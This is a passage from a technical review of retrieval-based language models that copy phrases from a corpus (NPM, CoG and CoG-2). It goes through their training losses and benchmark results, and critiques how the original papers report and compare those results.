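| RoBERTa | 1 | 72.1 |
| T5 3B | 8.5 | 59.3 |
| GPT-2, retrieved neighbours only | 2.2 | 49.3 |
| GPT-2 with kNN-LM | 2.2 | 73.4 |
| GPT-3 | 500 | 60.2 |
| GPT-3, calibrated | 500 | 69.5 |
| NPM | 1 | 76.4 |

Calibration here means discounting answers that a model tends to favour whatever the input.

GPT-2 with neighbours only also relies entirely on retrieval, but its vectors were not trained for this, and it did worse than plain GPT-2 (57.5%). Removing the vocabulary from a finished model therefore lowers its score, so much of NPM's performance must come from its training. The comparison is not exact, because GPT-2 reads only the text before the blank.

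More than half of NPM's lead over RoBERTa comes from two of the nine tasks: sorting questions by topic and telling film reviews from plot summaries. The two models are level on Amazon reviews. NPM also loses to GPT-2 with kNN-LM on three tasks, and nearly half of its net advantage over that system comes from the task of telling reviews from summaries, for which Min and colleagues wrote their own prompt.

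RoBERTa is the natural baseline because NPM started from it, but NPM also had 13 billion tokens of further training and a corpus to retrieve from. Min and colleagues do not report results for a RoBERTa with the same further training, so their results don't show how much of the 4.3-point gain comes from retrieval.

The comparison with GPT-3 is even weaker, because GPT-3 may not have had the word lists that helped GPT-2 so much. The paper describes using the same prompts and word lists for all models, but Min explains that some of GPT-3's scores came from an earlier paper and others from running that earlier paper's code.

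GPT-3 improved when its prompt included four labelled examples. Min and colleagues conclude that NPM beat a four-shot GPT-3 model 7.6 times its size but lost to those at least 19 times its size. Their numbers cover only two of the nine tasks and are less consistent than this summary. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, NPM scored 87.2%. The GPT-3 model 7.6 times its size scored 88.1% in one laboratory's tests and 59.1% in another's. The model 37 times its size scored 85.4%, or 86.9% with calibration, and the full GPT-3 ranged from 89.9% to 95.5%. The largest model was clearly better, but for the smaller ones the choice of prompt mattered more than size. Ordinary training on labelled data beat all of the zero-shot scores. RoBERTa trained this way scored 95.0% on SST-2.

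### Recalling facts

A second group of tests asked for names and facts, with no list of possible answers. NPM searched Wikipedia using its keyword step. The other models answered either from memory or with up to five passages from the same keyword search. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched exactly.

| Model | T-REx | T-REx without giveaway names | Google-RE | KAMEL | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
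|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPM | 34.5 | 29.0 | 27.9 | 15.6 | 32.2 | 10.8 |
| GPT-3 | 25.7 | 24.1 | 1.1 | 6.5 | 49.0 | 11.4 |
| GPT-3 with passages | 32.0 | 31.6 | 11.4 | 12.2 | 44.9 | 6.4 |
| OPT 13B with passages | 18.9 | 19.1 | 3.8 | 10.6 | 34.0 | 10.7 |
| T5 3B with passages | 21.6 | 19.0 | 18.5 | 16.2 | 39.6 | 10.8 |

T-REx and Google-RE consist of sentences to complete, such as "Joshua Mathiot died in ___". KAMEL puts similar facts as questions ("What is followed by So-Lo?"), and the other two tests contain ordinary questions. NPM does best on Google-RE by a wide margin. It also leads on T-REx, but loses that lead when the test excludes items whose answer can be guessed from the subject's name, as Apple can from "Apple Watch". NPM's score then drops by 5.5 points, while the score of GPT-3 with passages drops by only 0.4, which suggests that NPM owed part of its score to resemblances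 between names.

NPM does poorly on real questions. Min and colleagues write that it consistently outperforms models 37 times larger on the last three tests, with or without passages. Their own figures contradict this for TriviaQA, where OPT 13B with passages scores higher than NPM, and the much smaller T5 3B scores higher still. NPM answered about one in nine of the Natural Questions correctly. DensePhrases did nearly four times as well but, unlike NPM, had trained on questions.

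These comparisons also reflect the models of 2022. GPT-3 was less accurate on TriviaQA and Natural Questions when given passages, so it was evidently bad at using them there. Matching a model with that weakness is little evidence of how NPM would compare with one that uses its passages well.

NPM's more convincing advantage is with rare names. Min and colleagues sorted the answers by number of tokens, a rough measure of rarity. On the facts from T-REx and Google-RE, NPM's lead over GPT-3 generally grew as the answers got longer. This kind of test is useful because finding a rare context is different from predicting a rare word. Nishida, Morishita and colleagues (2025) point out in *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* that earlier work on kNN-LM had mainly shown that it could find rare contexts. However, a longer answer also gives an ordinary model more chances to make a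 mistake, so part of NPM's lead may come from selecting the whole answer at once.

### Replacing the corpus

To test whether NPM's knowledge comes from its corpus, Min and colleagues compared Wikipedia editions from August 2019 and August 2022. They collected one set of facts that differed between the editions or appeared only in the later one, and another set that had stayed the same. They kept only facts whose answer appears on the subject's own Wikipedia page. NPM then answered questions about both sets, first with the 2019 edition as its corpus and then with the 2022 edition. They did not retrain the encoder, which had seen no text later than 2019.

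Accuracy on the changed facts rose from 2.9% to 17.5%, while accuracy on the unchanged ones went from 18.9% to 19.5%. With the new edition, NPM could retrieve changed facts almost as well as unchanged ones. Only the corpus had changed, so it must have caused the improvement. This is stronger evidence of the corpus's influence than a plausible-looking source beside an answer, although it applies to the corpus as a whole and not to any particular passage.

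Ordinary models with retrieved passages improved in the same way, and OPT 13B rose from 2.8% to 16.6% on the changed facts. T5 scored higher than NPM on these facts overall, doing well on single-token answers but falling behind on longer ones. All these scores are strikingly low. NPM missed more than four in five answers, even though every answer was on the relevant Wikipedia page.

Like a newer corpus, a larger one helps. NPM's accuracy on T-REx and TriviaQA rose as Min and colleagues enlarged its Wikipedia corpus from 41 million tokens to the full 810 million.

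### Names in other languages

NPM's most surprising result is that it can "translate" names into languages it was never trained on. Given "The Korean translation of Banpo Bridge is: ___", it fills in the Korean name. It got an average of 52.4% right across 15 languages. With retrieved passages, OPT 13B got 24.6%, and mT5 XL, which is 11 times NPM's size and was trained on 101 languages, got 56.6%.

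This is possible because of how Min and colleagues built the test. They took the translations from the opening paragraphs of English Wikipedia articles, which often give a name in its original language in brackets. NPM's corpus is the same Wikipedia, so the model only has to recognize from the surrounding English that the string after "Korean:" belongs in the blank. It can copy that string without having learned the characters. NPM can't produce a translation that doesn't appear in its corpus.

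This is still a good example of how a fixed vocabulary limits a model. OPT had to spell out the name piece by piece, and it succeeded only 33.0% of the time even when given a passage that contained the answer. NPM succeeded 65.4% of the time when it searched only that passage.

However, NPM scored above 60% for Hebrew, Hindi and Greek but only about 33% for Czech, Polish and Turkish, which use the Latin alphabet. OPT 13B beat it on those three. In an English passage, a word in Hebrew letters stands out more than a Czech name does. NPM may be finding many of its answers by their script, which would make the test easier than it appears.

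### Extending the approach

In the 2024 dissertation, Min compares NPM's kind of output layer with other ways of using a corpus, and notes that it requires storing a vector for every token and uses the retrieved text only at the end of the computation, through a single dot product. RETRO, by contrast, processes retrieved text inside the network. NPM can select a phrase that someone has already written, but it has no step for combining two passages or working out an answer that neither contains.

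The dissertation also describes SILO, a later system that trains on freely licensed text and keeps copyrighted text in a replaceable datastore, so that owners can withdraw their work. SILO uses kNN-LM, which keeps the fixed vocabulary, although NPM would seem to suit this purpose well. On average, the datastore closed 90% of the performance gap between SILO and Pythia, a model of similar size trained mostly on copyrighted or restricted text. Here too, a model got much of the benefit of a corpus while keeping a fixed vocabulary.

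NPM's other major limitation is that it can't write a passage. The released model's official Hugging Face page, *NPM*, describes it as a tool for filling blanks and leaves text generation to future work. NPM's encoder learned from sentences with text on both sides of the blank, and its training rewarded only finding the missing phrase, not choosing one that another phrase could follow. To write from left to right, a copying model needs an encoder that can choose the next phrase using only the text before it.

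## Writing a passage by repeated copying

Lan and colleagues built CoG from two existing networks. GPT-2 processes only the text so far, so CoG can write from left to right. BERT, an encoder from Google, turns the phrases of the corpus into vectors. It can use the text on both sides of each phrase because the corpus is already written.

### The copying loop

At each step, GPT-2 computes a vector $q$ of 768 numbers from the text so far. CoG takes the dot product of $q$ with the vector of every phrase in the documents it has retrieved, and with the vectors of the 50,257 fallback tokens. A phrase's vector consists of 384 numbers for its first token and 384 for its last. A single softmax converts all the dot products into probabilities.

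CoG can then take the most probable candidate, a method called greedy search, or draw one at random. For random draws, Lan and colleagues used nucleus sampling, which draws from the smallest group of top candidates whose probabilities add up to 95%. CoG appends its choice to the text, splits it into ordinary tokens, and runs GPT-2 over them to get the next $q$. GPT-2 receives the same input whether the words came from a document or from the fallback vocabulary.

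In the Dune example, which starts from "The Dune film was released", CoG goes through this loop six times.

| Step | What CoG appends | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | in theaters on October 22, 2021 in the United States | Copied phrase |
| 2 | and was extremely well-received by critics and audiences | Copied phrase |
| 3 | Before | Fallback token |
| 4 | that | Fallback token |
| 5 | , | Fallback token |
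| 6 | the film premiered at the 78th International Film Festival on September 3, 2021. | Copied phrase |

Nearly all the words come from the copied phrases. But "Before that" has no source, and it adds the claim that the premiere came before the release. The two copied dates happen to support this claim. In an output from the paper's tests, CoG instead uses the fallback vocabulary for the punctuation that ends a film title and a sentence, and later copies the name "Magic Roundabout television series" as a single phrase.

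Identical phrases from different documents count as separate candidates. Suppose "in the United States" occurs in three retrieved documents, with probabilities of 0.10, 0.08 and 0.07, and "in Canada" occurs once, with 0.12. Greedy search picks "in Canada", and its source is the one document that contains it. Adding up the occurrences, as NPM does, would select "in the United States" instead, with a total of 0.25, but the phrase would then have three sources.

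With sampling, CoG is still about twice as likely to write "in the United States" as "in Canada", because drawing any of the three entries produces the first phrase. The random draw also determines which of the three documents becomes the source.

### Cutting up the training text

Ordinary text doesn't mark which phrases could have been copied from another document, so Lan and colleagues had to add those marks. Their algorithm goes through each training document from left to right, looking for the longest run of tokens that also appears in another document. If the run is longer than two tokens, the algorithm cuts it out as a phrase and records where it found the match. Otherwise it cuts off a single token and labels it a fallback token. Then it continues from the next uncut token.

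Take the sentence "The bridge was built in 1932 and carries two lanes." and count each word and the full stop as one token. Suppose that one related document contains "The bridge was built in 1957", another contains "a line that opened in 1932 and carries trams", and a third mentions "two lanes". The result is

> [The bridge was built in] [1932 and carries] two lanes .

The first phrase stops after "in" because the years differ. The next match is three tokens long, the minimum length. "Two lanes" has a match that is too short, so its words become fallback tokens, as does the full stop.

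The algorithm is greedy, meaning that it takes the longest piece it can at each point, even if a shorter one would leave a better piece for later. As a result, it sometimes cuts the text where a person would not. The document about the tram line contains "in 1932 and carries", so cutting after "built" would have kept the date together with its preposition. But by the time the algorithm reaches the year, it has already copied "in" as part of the previous piece.

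Searching millions of documents for matches would take too long, so Lan and colleagues searched only the 1,024 that the retriever DPR ranked as most similar. CoG also uses DPR when writing.

### The two training losses

Once a document is in $n$ pieces, CoG learns to predict each piece from the text before it. For piece $k$, let $q_k$ be GPT-2's vector for the preceding text and $p_k$ the vector of the piece itself. If the piece is a phrase, BERT computes $p_k$ from the document where the algorithm found the match. If the piece is a fallback token, $p_k$ is that token's ordinary vector. The phrase loss is

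$$\mathcal{L}_p = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \log \frac{e^{\,q_k \cdot p_k}}{\sum_{j \in P_k} e^{\,q_k \cdot p_j} + \sum_{w \in V} e^{\,q_k \cdot v_w}},$$

where $P_k$ contains all the phrases in the matching document, $V$ contains the fallback tokens and $v_w$ is the vector of token $w$. (An appendix describes the competing phrases as those in the whole training batch, but either way there are far fewer of them than the roughly 950,000 that compete when CoG writes.)

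This loss treats only one phrase in one place as correct, whereas NPM's treats any of several occurrences as correct. In the bridge example, the correct phrase is "The bridge was built in" from the document about 1957. The shorter "The bridge was built", from the same document, counts as wrong, and so does the token "The", though both would be good ways to begin the sentence. In *Flow of Spans*, Xue, Song and colleagues (2026) object to learning from one fixed way of cutting text into phrases, and they vary the cuts at random in their own model.

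The other loss is the standard one for language models, which predicts every token of the document from the tokens before it:

$$\mathcal{L}_t = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log \frac{e^{\,q_i \cdot v_{D_i}}}{\sum_{w \in V} e^{\,q_i \cdot v_w}}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of tokens, $D_i$ is the $i$-th token, and $q_i$ is the vector of the text before it. Training minimizes $\mathcal{L}_p + \mathcal{L}_t$.

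Lan and colleagues added the token loss so that CoG could still write token by token. The phrase loss alone would train only five predictions in the bridge sentence, one for each piece, and none of them involves choosing "bridge" after "The" or "built" after "was". The token loss covers all eleven tokens. Common word sequences are the most likely to appear in other documents, so a model trained only with the phrase loss would get the least practice at writing them token by token. When the corpus had no suitable phrase, the model would have to write with tokens it had hardly learned to combine.

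The token loss isn't enough on its own either. It doesn't involve BERT, so nothing would bring the vectors of phrases close to those of the texts they could continue.

At the start of the bridge sentence, the phrase loss lowers the score of "The" and the token loss raises it. The two losses are compatible because the token loss compares tokens only with one another, so "The" can score higher than every other token and still score lower than a phrase. CoG-2 keeps the token loss for the same reason, as Cao and colleagues explain, but gives it an adjustable weight. Lan and colleagues give no results for a CoG trained with only one of the losses, so the case for using both depends on this reasoning.

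### Results on Wikipedia text

Lan and colleagues trained CoG on WikiText-103, about 100 million words of Wikipedia text that also served as its corpus. Each system was given the first 32 tokens of an unseen test passage and generated the next 128. The main measure was MAUVE, which scores how closely a set of generated texts resembles a set of human ones on a scale from 0 to 100. It uses a language model (here GPT-2 Large) to turn each text into a vector, sorts the vectors into groups, and compares how the generated and human texts are distributed across the groups. The score depends on the settings, so it is useful for comparing systems within one experiment but means little by itself.

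The 2023 paper has three experiments, which differ in their corpus and test texts. Each cell in this table of MAUVE scores lists greedy search first and nucleus sampling second.

| System | WikiText-103 | Legal text | WikiText-103, larger corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, fine-tuned on WikiText-103 | 19.87 / 23.43 | 20.32 / 25.21 | 19.87 / 23.43 |
| GPT-2, also fine-tuned on the new corpus | – | 23.00 / 26.85 | 20.21 / 21.31 |
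| kNN-LM | 19.92 / 22.50 | 23.31 / 24.75 | 23.21 / 23.39 |
| RETRO | 21.19 / 22.86 | 18.70 / 20.35 | 19.75 / 22.87 |
| CoG | 26.01 / 26.14 | 21.31 / 28.14 | 24.68 / 26.97 |

On WikiText-103, CoG leads by 2.7 MAUVE points when every system samples and by more with greedy search. Greedy search tends to make ordinary models repeat themselves. In GPT-2's greedy texts, 44% of the two-token sequences were repeats of earlier ones, compared with 28% in CoG's. Lan and colleagues conclude that CoG is less prone to this repetition, which seems right, but its greedy texts are still much more repetitive than its sampled ones (7%). The two sets have almost the same MAUVE score, so the metric evidently doesn't reflect much of this difference in repetition.

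Some differences between the systems favour CoG. It has 248 million parameters, twice as many as GPT-2, although half of them belong to BERT, which runs beforehand. RETRO is a weak baseline here because Lan and colleagues had no pretrained version and trained one from scratch on WikiText-103 alone. The other systems started from a GPT-2 already trained on far more text.

Three native speakers also preferred CoG to the fine-tuned GPT-2 when they compared the systems' continuations of 100 prompts, discussing any disagreements. They judged CoG better for 48 prompts and worse for 28, with no preference for the other 24. If neither system were better, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time, so the preference is probably real. The graders considered whether the text was fluent, informative and varied, but were not asked whether it was true. That omission matters because CoG's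 main attraction is that readers can check its sources.

Liu, Ji and colleagues later found a smaller advantage when they ran CoG themselves with sampling in *Generation with Dynamic Vocabulary* (2024). CoG led GPT-2 by only 0.9 points on WikiText-103 and was slightly behind the fine-tuned GPT-2 on legal text.

### Why there is no perplexity score

Papers on language models usually report perplexity, the measure by which kNN-LM showed its gains. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$, it is

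$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right).$$

A perplexity of 20 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens. Lan and colleagues left out the perplexity comparison because CoG doesn't compute a distribution over a fixed vocabulary for each next token, which makes the comparison unreliable.

Perplexity is sensitive to the choice of vocabulary even without any copying. With a single word in the vocabulary, it would be a perfect 1. *CoTK* (2020), a paper on evaluating text generators, reports an experiment that trained the same kind of model with ever smaller vocabularies. Reducing the vocabulary from 30,765 words to 1,900 improved perplexity from 14.15 to 11.49 because there were fewer words to choose between. A version of the measure that corrects for this worsened from 14.17 to 17.13.

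CoG's vocabulary changes with the documents it retrieves, and CoG can also write the same text in several ways. After "She moved to", it might copy "New York" from one document with probability 0.2 or from another with probability 0.1. It might also write "New" and then "York" as fallback tokens, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.15. The probability of "New York" is the sum of all three, 0.45, so counting only the fallback tokens would give a third of the correct value.

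The number of routes grows quickly with length, since a text of $n$ tokens can be cut into pieces in $2^{n-1}$ ways and each piece may have many sources. A program can add up their probabilities without listing them all. It works from left to right and stores, for each position, the total probability of having written the text up to there. For each piece that could end at a new position, it multiplies the piece's probability by the total stored where the piece starts, and the sum of these products is the new position's total. Xue and colleagues, following Cao and colleagues, use this method to estimate how likely a model is to give each answer to a multiple-choice question. A perplexity for CoG could therefore have been computed, though it would have taken more work and depended on which documents the retriever found.

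The copying models of Godey and Artzi avoid the problem by adding up the copying probabilities for each token and blending the result with an ordinary distribution over the fixed vocabulary. Their perplexity can be compared directly with that of a model without copying. At 1.7 billion parameters, it was 0.5 to 1.5 points lower on kinds of documents not used in training.

As a substitute, Lan and colleagues measured how predictable the generated texts were to another model, GPT-2 Large. The human continuations had a perplexity of 18.6. The fine-tuned GPT-2's texts had a perplexity of 3.3 with greedy search, because repetitive text is easy to predict, and 37.1 with sampling. CoG's texts had 10.4 with greedy search and 27.2 with sampling, both closer to the human figure. This is mildly encouraging, but phrases that people wrote will tend to score like human text on this test even when they don't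 belong together.

### Changing the corpus

For the second experiment, Lan and colleagues took the CoG they had trained on Wikipedia and, without further training, replaced its corpus with the English half of Law-MT, a collection of legal texts and their translations. With sampling, CoG scored 28.14, compared with 26.85 for a GPT-2 trained on the legal texts. The paper reports this lead as 2.93 points, but the difference between the two scores is 1.29. The 2.93 figure is CoG's lead over the GPT-2 trained only on Wikipedia.

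The smaller lead disappears with greedy search, where CoG scored 21.31 and the fine-tuned GPT-2 scored 23.00. It would otherwise be impressive, since CoG had never trained on legal text. People preferred CoG's legal continuations by 52% to 36%. If the graders again saw 100 prompts, a split like that would occur by chance about one time in nine, so this is weaker evidence than the result on Wikipedia. Legal writing also relies on set phrases, which should make it unusually easy to write by copying.

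A new corpus doesn't help every model that copies phrases. *Kathleen Writes* (2026) covers a small model that mixes phrases from a corpus with words it chooses freely. Phrases from the model's own corpus improved its text considerably. The same amount of material from a foreign corpus did no better than no phrases, and using four times as much didn't help. Changing the corpus may work only when the new corpus matches the new test texts, as it did in the CoG experiment.

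The third experiment kept the WikiText-103 test but gave CoG a much larger corpus, an English Wikipedia with over 3 billion words. CoG's score with sampling rose from 26.14 to 26.97, again without retraining. When Lan and colleagues added random portions of the new corpus, the score began to rise only once they added more than 1%. Training GPT-2 on the larger corpus lowered its score, which they attribute to differences between the two corpora.

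The gain is small for about thirty times as much text, and with greedy search CoG got worse, falling from 26.01 to 24.68. One possible reason is that greedy search always takes the top candidate, and a larger corpus contains more phrases that might score too high by chance.

The test passages come from Wikipedia, so the larger corpus might contain them, and CoG could then score well by copying the continuation it was supposed to write. Xue and colleagues checked for this leakage by retrieving 1,024 documents for each test passage. Only 8 of the 4,358 passages had identical text in any of the retrieved documents. That is reassuring, although a search for identical text would miss edited or reformatted copies.

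### Copyright and mistakes at the joins

Because the owner of the corpus can change it, the owner is also responsible for what is in it. Lan and colleagues warn against including private information or documents under strict copyright, and advise users to check the rights to each source. They also advise quoting the source of a long phrase. This would take an extra step, because CoG's output doesn't mark which words were copied, but a program could add the quotation marks and references.

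References like these would also help readers find errors, some of which Lan and colleagues point out in their own examples. In a passage about a storm, CoG copied a wind speed of "106 km/h" and then "75 mph", but 106 km/h is about 66 mph. In the document that supplied the second phrase, 75 mph is the conversion of 120 km/h. CoG copied both numbers correctly but was wrong to combine them.

Another error comes from ending a copied phrase too soon. A source describes the Prussian army's agreement in 1795 to leave the "Rhine and Main river valleys". CoG copied only "Rhine and Main" and continued with "rivers", so its text omitted the valleys.

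## Deciding which phrase and which source to learn from

Ordinary text doesn't show where to cut it into phrases or which document each phrase should come from, so CoG uses a longest-match rule to decide both. Cao and colleagues illustrate the problem with the sentence "Flag burning sends a powerful message", whose six words can be divided in 32 ways. One way is to copy "Flag burning" from an article about the protest, write "sends" as a fallback token, and copy "a powerful message" from an article about a song. If the corpus contained "Flag burning" 40 times and "a powerful message" 1,000 times, this division alone would give 40,000 ways to produce the sentence.

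A model can produce the same text by copying different phrases from different sources, but what it learns depends on which ones it is trained to copy. If it takes "a powerful message" from an article about a song to use in a passage about flag burning, the English is fine, but a reader who looked up the source would learn nothing about flag burning.

Question answering has a smaller version of this problem. Min, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *A Discrete Hard EM Approach for Weakly Supervised Question Answering*, give the example of a question about which composer Clara Wieck married in 1840. The accompanying document mentions Robert Schumann six times. One mention identifies him as her husband, and another concerns an episode of *Seinfeld*. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to mention $i$, training can minimize either of two losses:

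$$-\log \sum_i p_i \qquad \text{or} \qquad -\log \max_i p_i.$$

With the sum, the model can score well by finding any of the six mentions, including the *Seinfeld* one. With the maximum, it trains only on the mention it currently rates highest. The paper used the maximum and gained 2 to 10 points over earlier methods. This approach depends on the model's early ratings being reasonably good, because a model that starts by rating the *Seinfeld* mention highest will be trained to rate it even higher.

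NPM's loss is of the first kind, and CoG-2's training comes close to the second. But CoG-2's problem is harder, because ordinary prose often has no single correct source.

### First targets from grammar and context

Cao and colleagues choose CoG-2's first targets by rule. They divide the training text into phrases using the same filters that pruned the phrase table, so each phrase must be a short grammatical unit that is neither very common nor very rare. The frequency limits depend on the phrase's length. If they applied the standard formula to their 29.5 million blocks of Wikipedia text, a two-word phrase had to occur in roughly 23 to 810 blocks and a ten-word phrase in roughly 14 to 90. The filters remove most of the possible routes, but a phrase can still have hundreds of copies.

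BM25 first narrows the copies to ten. The DensePhrases encoder then compares the phrase in its training text with each candidate in its own context, and the most similar candidate becomes the source. This should favour a passage about protest over one about a song. However, the encoder uses the words on both sides of a phrase, while CoG-2 has only the words before it when it writes, so some of these targets may be impossible to predict.

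Grammatical units may not be the best targets. Liu and colleagues, whose model can add any phrase to its vocabulary, compared phrases cut by CoG's rule with random runs of two to five words. Training on the random runs gave MAUVE scores of 24.0 to 25.7, against 21.3 to 22.9 for CoG's rule. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model learns more from arbitrary runs because these have more complex connections with their context. The comparison did not include grammatical units, and their phrase vectors ignore the surrounding text, so the result may not apply to CoG-2.

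### Training on the model's own retrievals

The rules don't account for what CoG-2 can find, so Cao and colleagues let the model revise its targets. Periodically during training, CoG-2 searches its whole table for the 128 phrases it ranks highest as continuations of the text so far. The highest-ranked phrase that matches the next words of the training text becomes the new target. If none matches, the old target stays.

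In the paper's example, the training text is "Go right for the top when you want to make things happen", and CoG-2 has reached "you". The old target is "want". Suppose the search returns "want", "want to", "want to make things happen", "need" and "can". The first three match the text. If CoG-2 scores "want to make things happen" highest of the three, that phrase becomes the new target.

The only requirement for a source is that its phrase match the words in the text. If CoG-2 ranks the song article first for "a powerful message", the next round of training makes it rank that article even higher. The phrase vectors are fixed, so training moves the vector of the text about flag burning closer to that of the phrase in the song article.

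The loss compares the target with a set $N$ of wrong answers, called negatives. With $q$ for the vector of the text so far, $v_s$ for that of the chosen copy and $v_t$ for that of a negative, training minimizes

$$-\log \frac{e^{q \cdot v_s}}{e^{q \cdot v_s} + \sum_{t \in N} e^{q \cdot v_t}},$$

together with the usual loss for predicting single tokens. The negatives are the other phrases in the training batch and the rest of the 128 search results. The search results are especially hard to rule out, since CoG-2 has just ranked them highly. "Need" and "can" become negatives in the example, although "when you need" is perfectly good English. "Want" and "want to" do not, because Cao and colleagues drop every phrase that matches the beginning of the true continuation.

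The same exemption applies to all other copies of the chosen phrase. Training raises the score of one copy but doesn't directly lower the scores of the rest, so it guides CoG-2's choice of words much more firmly than its choice of source.

Liu and colleagues made the opposite choice, though neither paper tests the other's rule. They found that their model confused a phrase with shorter and longer versions of itself, so they added those versions as negatives. When the phrases were random runs of words, this lowered perplexity from 17.0 to 8.0 but raised MAUVE only from 24.7 to 25.7.

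### Adding up the routes to a text

The probability of a text is the sum of the probabilities of all the ways to generate it, as with "New York" earlier. Cao and colleagues use the example "The Moon rises". Suppose CoG-2 gives "The" a probability of 0.3, "Moon" 0.4 after "The", and "rises" 0.5 after "The Moon". It could also begin with the phrase "The Moon", with probability 0.06, or generate the whole sentence as one phrase, with probability 0.02.

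| Route | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The → Moon → rises | 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.06 |
| The Moon → rises | 0.06 × 0.5 | 0.03 |
| The Moon rises | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The total is 0.11, nearly twice the probability of the token-by-token route. For longer texts, let $a_j$ be the total probability of having written the first $j$ tokens, $x_1$ to $x_j$, with $a_0 = 1$. Then

$$a_j = \sum_{i<j} a_i \; p(x_{i+1} \dots x_j \mid x_1 \dots x_i).$$

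In the example, $a_1$ is 0.3, $a_2$ is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.18, and $a_3$ is 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.02 = 0.11. The number of terms grows only with the square of the length. This shortcut works because CoG-2 splits every copied phrase back into tokens before continuing, so "The Moon" gives the same vector whether CoG-2 wrote it in one step or two.

Ordinary models don't have this advantage, because although they can usually spell a string with different sequences of tokens too, each sequence is a different input. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) proves that computing the exact sum for such models is #P-hard, so no efficient method is known and probably none exists. In practice people ignore the alternatives, and this does little harm. *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) estimates that ignoring them changes the logarithm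 of the probability by no more than 0.5% in most cases. CoG-2 can't ignore them, because they include the sequences that contain its phrases.

For multiple-choice questions, Cao and colleagues attach each option to the question and take the most probable result as CoG-2's answer. An option that is in the phrase table can be generated in an extra way, which can raise its total probability whether or not it is correct. This total is approximate because CoG-2 computes probabilities over only its 128 best candidates. If this limit were applied strictly, an option that needs any other token would have zero probability. Cao and colleagues don't explain how they handle that case.

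### Multiple-choice results

The models answered questions from five tests without any training on them. OpenBookQA and ARC-Challenge cover school science, MedMCQA and Med-USMLE cover medicine, and TruthfulQA targets common misconceptions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | GPT-2, fine-tuned | kNN-LM | RETRO | CoG | CoG-2 | CoG-2, fallback tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
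| TruthfulQA | 29.73 | 30.27 | 27.53 | 34.11 | 34.27 | 28.63 |
| OpenBookQA | 23.47 | 22.93 | 26.13 | 35.47 | 36.27 | 23.73 |
| ARC-Challenge | 23.92 | 24.82 | 22.21 | 27.24 | 28.27 | 22.51 |
| MedMCQA | 28.33 | 27.96 | 25.68 | 29.07 | 29.44 | 27.42 |
| Med-USMLE | 24.19 | 24.72 | 25.33 | 25.07 | 25.69 | 24.80 |

Cao and colleagues emphasize the gain on OpenBookQA, from 23.47% for GPT-2 to 36.27% for CoG-2. They had removed questions whose options were all single words, which suits a model that copies phrases. The percentages fit a remaining set of 375 questions, of which GPT-2 answered 88 correctly and CoG-2 answered 136, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

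But CoG answered 133 questions, so nearly all of the gain came from using phrases. CoG-2's direct search and new training method added three more. Self-training didn't help here either. Accuracy on OpenBookQA was 37.07% without it and 36.27% after two rounds.

Guessing among four options would score 25% on average, and many of the scores in the table are close to that. On Med-USMLE, which has at most 1,273 questions, guessing would score between about 22.6% and 27.4% in 95% of attempts, and every system in the table falls within that range. GPT-2 also scored at the level of guessing on OpenBookQA, so the headline result is a rise in accuracy from guessing to a little over a third.

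Cao and colleagues also trained the systems from random starting weights. CoG-2 still got 35.20% on OpenBookQA, so they conclude that their method depends little on pretrained models. Another possible explanation is that these questions, scored this way, hardly measure what GPT-2 learned in pretraining, since its score fell by only about a point, to 22.40%, when it was trained from random weights.

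Cao and colleagues then replaced the Wikipedia phrase table, which had 137 million phrases, with a table of 3 million phrases from a small medical collection. Accuracy rose from 29.44% to 29.50% on MedMCQA and from 25.69% to 26.38% on Med-USMLE. These gains are too small to mean much, but it is encouraging that a table about 2% of the size did no worse.

### CoG-2's writing

For open-ended writing, each system received 128 tokens from a text in MiniPile, the mixed collection CoG-2 was trained on, and continued it for another 128. Diversity in this table measures how little a text repeats itself, with 100 meaning no repetition.

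| System | MAUVE | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, not fine-tuned | 69.68 | 83.14 |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 42.61 | 78.72 |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned, without reference lists | 60.23 | – |
| kNN-LM | 13.07 | 88.10 |
| RETRO | 62.39 | 80.96 |
| CoG | 52.27 | 55.04 |
| CoG-2, no self-training | 7.86 | 81.14 |
| CoG-2, one round | 64.49 | 70.15 |
| CoG-2, two rounds | 81.58 | 76.26 |

The paper's abstract reports an improvement from 42.61 to 81.58, but this compares CoG-2 with a GPT-2 that fine-tuning had made much worse. CoG-2's lead over the untuned GPT-2 is 12 points, rather than 39.

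Cao and colleagues examined why the fine-tuned model had done poorly and found headings such as "References" and "External Links" in 27% of its outputs. Removing those outputs raised its score to 60.23. They attribute the headings to Wikipedia, where articles end with such sections. This suggests that they fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia, while CoG-2 was trained on the collection that supplied the test. If so, the comparison was unfair, and the untuned GPT-2 is the better baseline.

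The human ratings are more convincing. On a scale from 1 to 4, CoG-2's continuations of 100 texts scored 2.70 for coherence and 2.67 for informativeness, compared with 2.33 and 2.35 for the untuned GPT-2. The two models scored almost the same on fluency and grammar. This comparison did not include CoG.

Self-training greatly improved CoG-2's MAUVE score. With only the targets from grammar and context, CoG-2 scored 7.86, far below a GPT-2 that had no corpus. Rounds of self-training after the second brought no noticeable gain. The improvement could come from the better targets or from the hard negatives, which the same searches produce. The version without self-training presumably lacked the hard negatives too, so the test can't separate the two effects.

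A high MAUVE score also does not require copying. Cao and colleagues report that CoG-2 still wrote high-quality text when restricted to fallback tokens, though the text was less factual.

CoG did worse in later tests than in its original paper. Lan and colleagues had found it ahead of GPT-2, but it later fell behind the untuned model, and Cao and colleagues describe its output as often repetitive and meaningless. When Liu and colleagues ran CoG with greedy search on WikiText-103, it scored 21.61, compared with 26.01 in the original paper. CoG-2 has had no comparable re-test. Liu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they couldn't include it because no code was available, and Xue and colleagues also leave it out of their comparisons.

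### Learning from many routes at once

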